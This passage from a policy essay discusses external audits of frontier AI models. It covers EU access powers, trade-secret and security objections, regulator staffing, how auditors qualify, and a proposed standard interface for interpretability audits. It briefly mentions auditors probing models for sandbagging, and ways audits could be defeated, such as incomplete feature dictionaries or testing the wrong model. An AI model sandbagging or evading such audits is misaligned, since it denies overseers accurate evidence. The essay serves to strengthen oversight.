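An interpretability interface would be most useful at AAL-2 and above. At AAL-2, auditors use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, and at AAL-3 they do comprehensive interpretability research. But adding an interface to an AAL-1 audit wouldn't make it an AAL-2 audit, because the auditors would still have to interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers get the model they examined.

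The two scales don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include raw output scores at their lowest level, while the other scale doesn't include log-probabilities until AL2. A company that advertised "level 2 access" without naming the scale could therefore mislead people. Broad access also doesn't guarantee high assurance. Article 92 could give the Commission access to weights, activations and staff-level tools, as an AAL-3 audit would, but AAL-3 also requires years of continuous oversight, which a single evaluation with a deadline doesn't provide.

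### Objections to compulsory access

Companies worry that auditors will reveal trade secrets. Confidentiality duties reduce this risk, and auditors don't all need to see the same material. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest tiered permissions, access that expires, and clean rooms (isolated environments for examining sensitive information). They designed these measures for internal auditors, who report to the company's board, but most would work for external auditors too. Brundage and colleagues add a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and report it.

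The security objection is stronger, because a regulator with copies of several companies' weights would be an attractive target for spies. But the law doesn't require the regulator to hold copies. The Commission can use an API or work on the developer's infrastructure, and the safeguards for voluntary audits apply here too. A harder problem is that experts who examine several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. Rules on later employment can limit this but not fully prevent it.

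Regulators may also lack the staff to use the access they are given. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six on its assessment of OpenAI. Forty people could form only six such teams, even if they did nothing else. The safety chapter of the Code applies to only a few developers, which makes the task more manageable, but the AI Office will need outside experts for most deep evaluations.

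This raises the objection that approved auditors could become a closed group. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them may later benefit from the system they commented on. If the scores reward past access to frontier models, they will favour organisations that developers have already chosen to admit.

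Removing all qualifications would be worse, since an incompetent auditor can wrongly reassure the public. Newcomers could instead qualify by finding planted faults in test models, as AuditBench's agents tried to do, or by publishing audits of open-weight models, neither of which requires an invitation from a developer. Regulators could also reserve some evaluations for teams with no recent industry contracts and pay them from public funds or a levy on developers.

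### Could a law require a standard interface?

The Commission may already be able to require something close to an interpretability interface for a single evaluation. Its order has to specify the technical means and tools by which the developer provides access, and that access could include reading and changing the activations at chosen layers. The implementing regulation covers only the Commission's own evaluations, so giving outside auditors a permanent interface would probably require legislators to pass a new law or developers to accept a stronger Code.

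A standard would let auditors run the same test on models from several companies without negotiating each time or rewriting their software. It would also let a second team repeat the test, and it would stop developers from quietly removing a function that had produced an embarrassing result, as companies have been free to do with log-probabilities.

It would be a mistake for the law to require access to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features specifically. Some of Goodfire's own researchers already doubt that SAEs are needed, and auditors can't certify that an SAE's dictionary of features is complete. A developer could meet a legal duty to "provide features" with a dictionary that missed the dangerous ones, then cite the audit's failure to find any as evidence of safety.

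Legislators could avoid this by standardising the basic operations that most methods need. The developer would have to let a vetted auditor:

- run any text through a named version of the model, with full control over the prompt's format
- read the activations at any layer, and add to or replace them
- compute gradients
- run the auditor's own code on the results, without the developer seeing it
- repeat the work on the same version until the audit and any dispute over it have ended

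NDIF already offers much of this for open-weight models, which suggests that the technology is not the main obstacle. Auditors could bring an SAE, a probe or a method not yet invented. The law would still have to require proof that the interface runs the model customers use, because a standard interface to the wrong model would make misleading results easier to produce.
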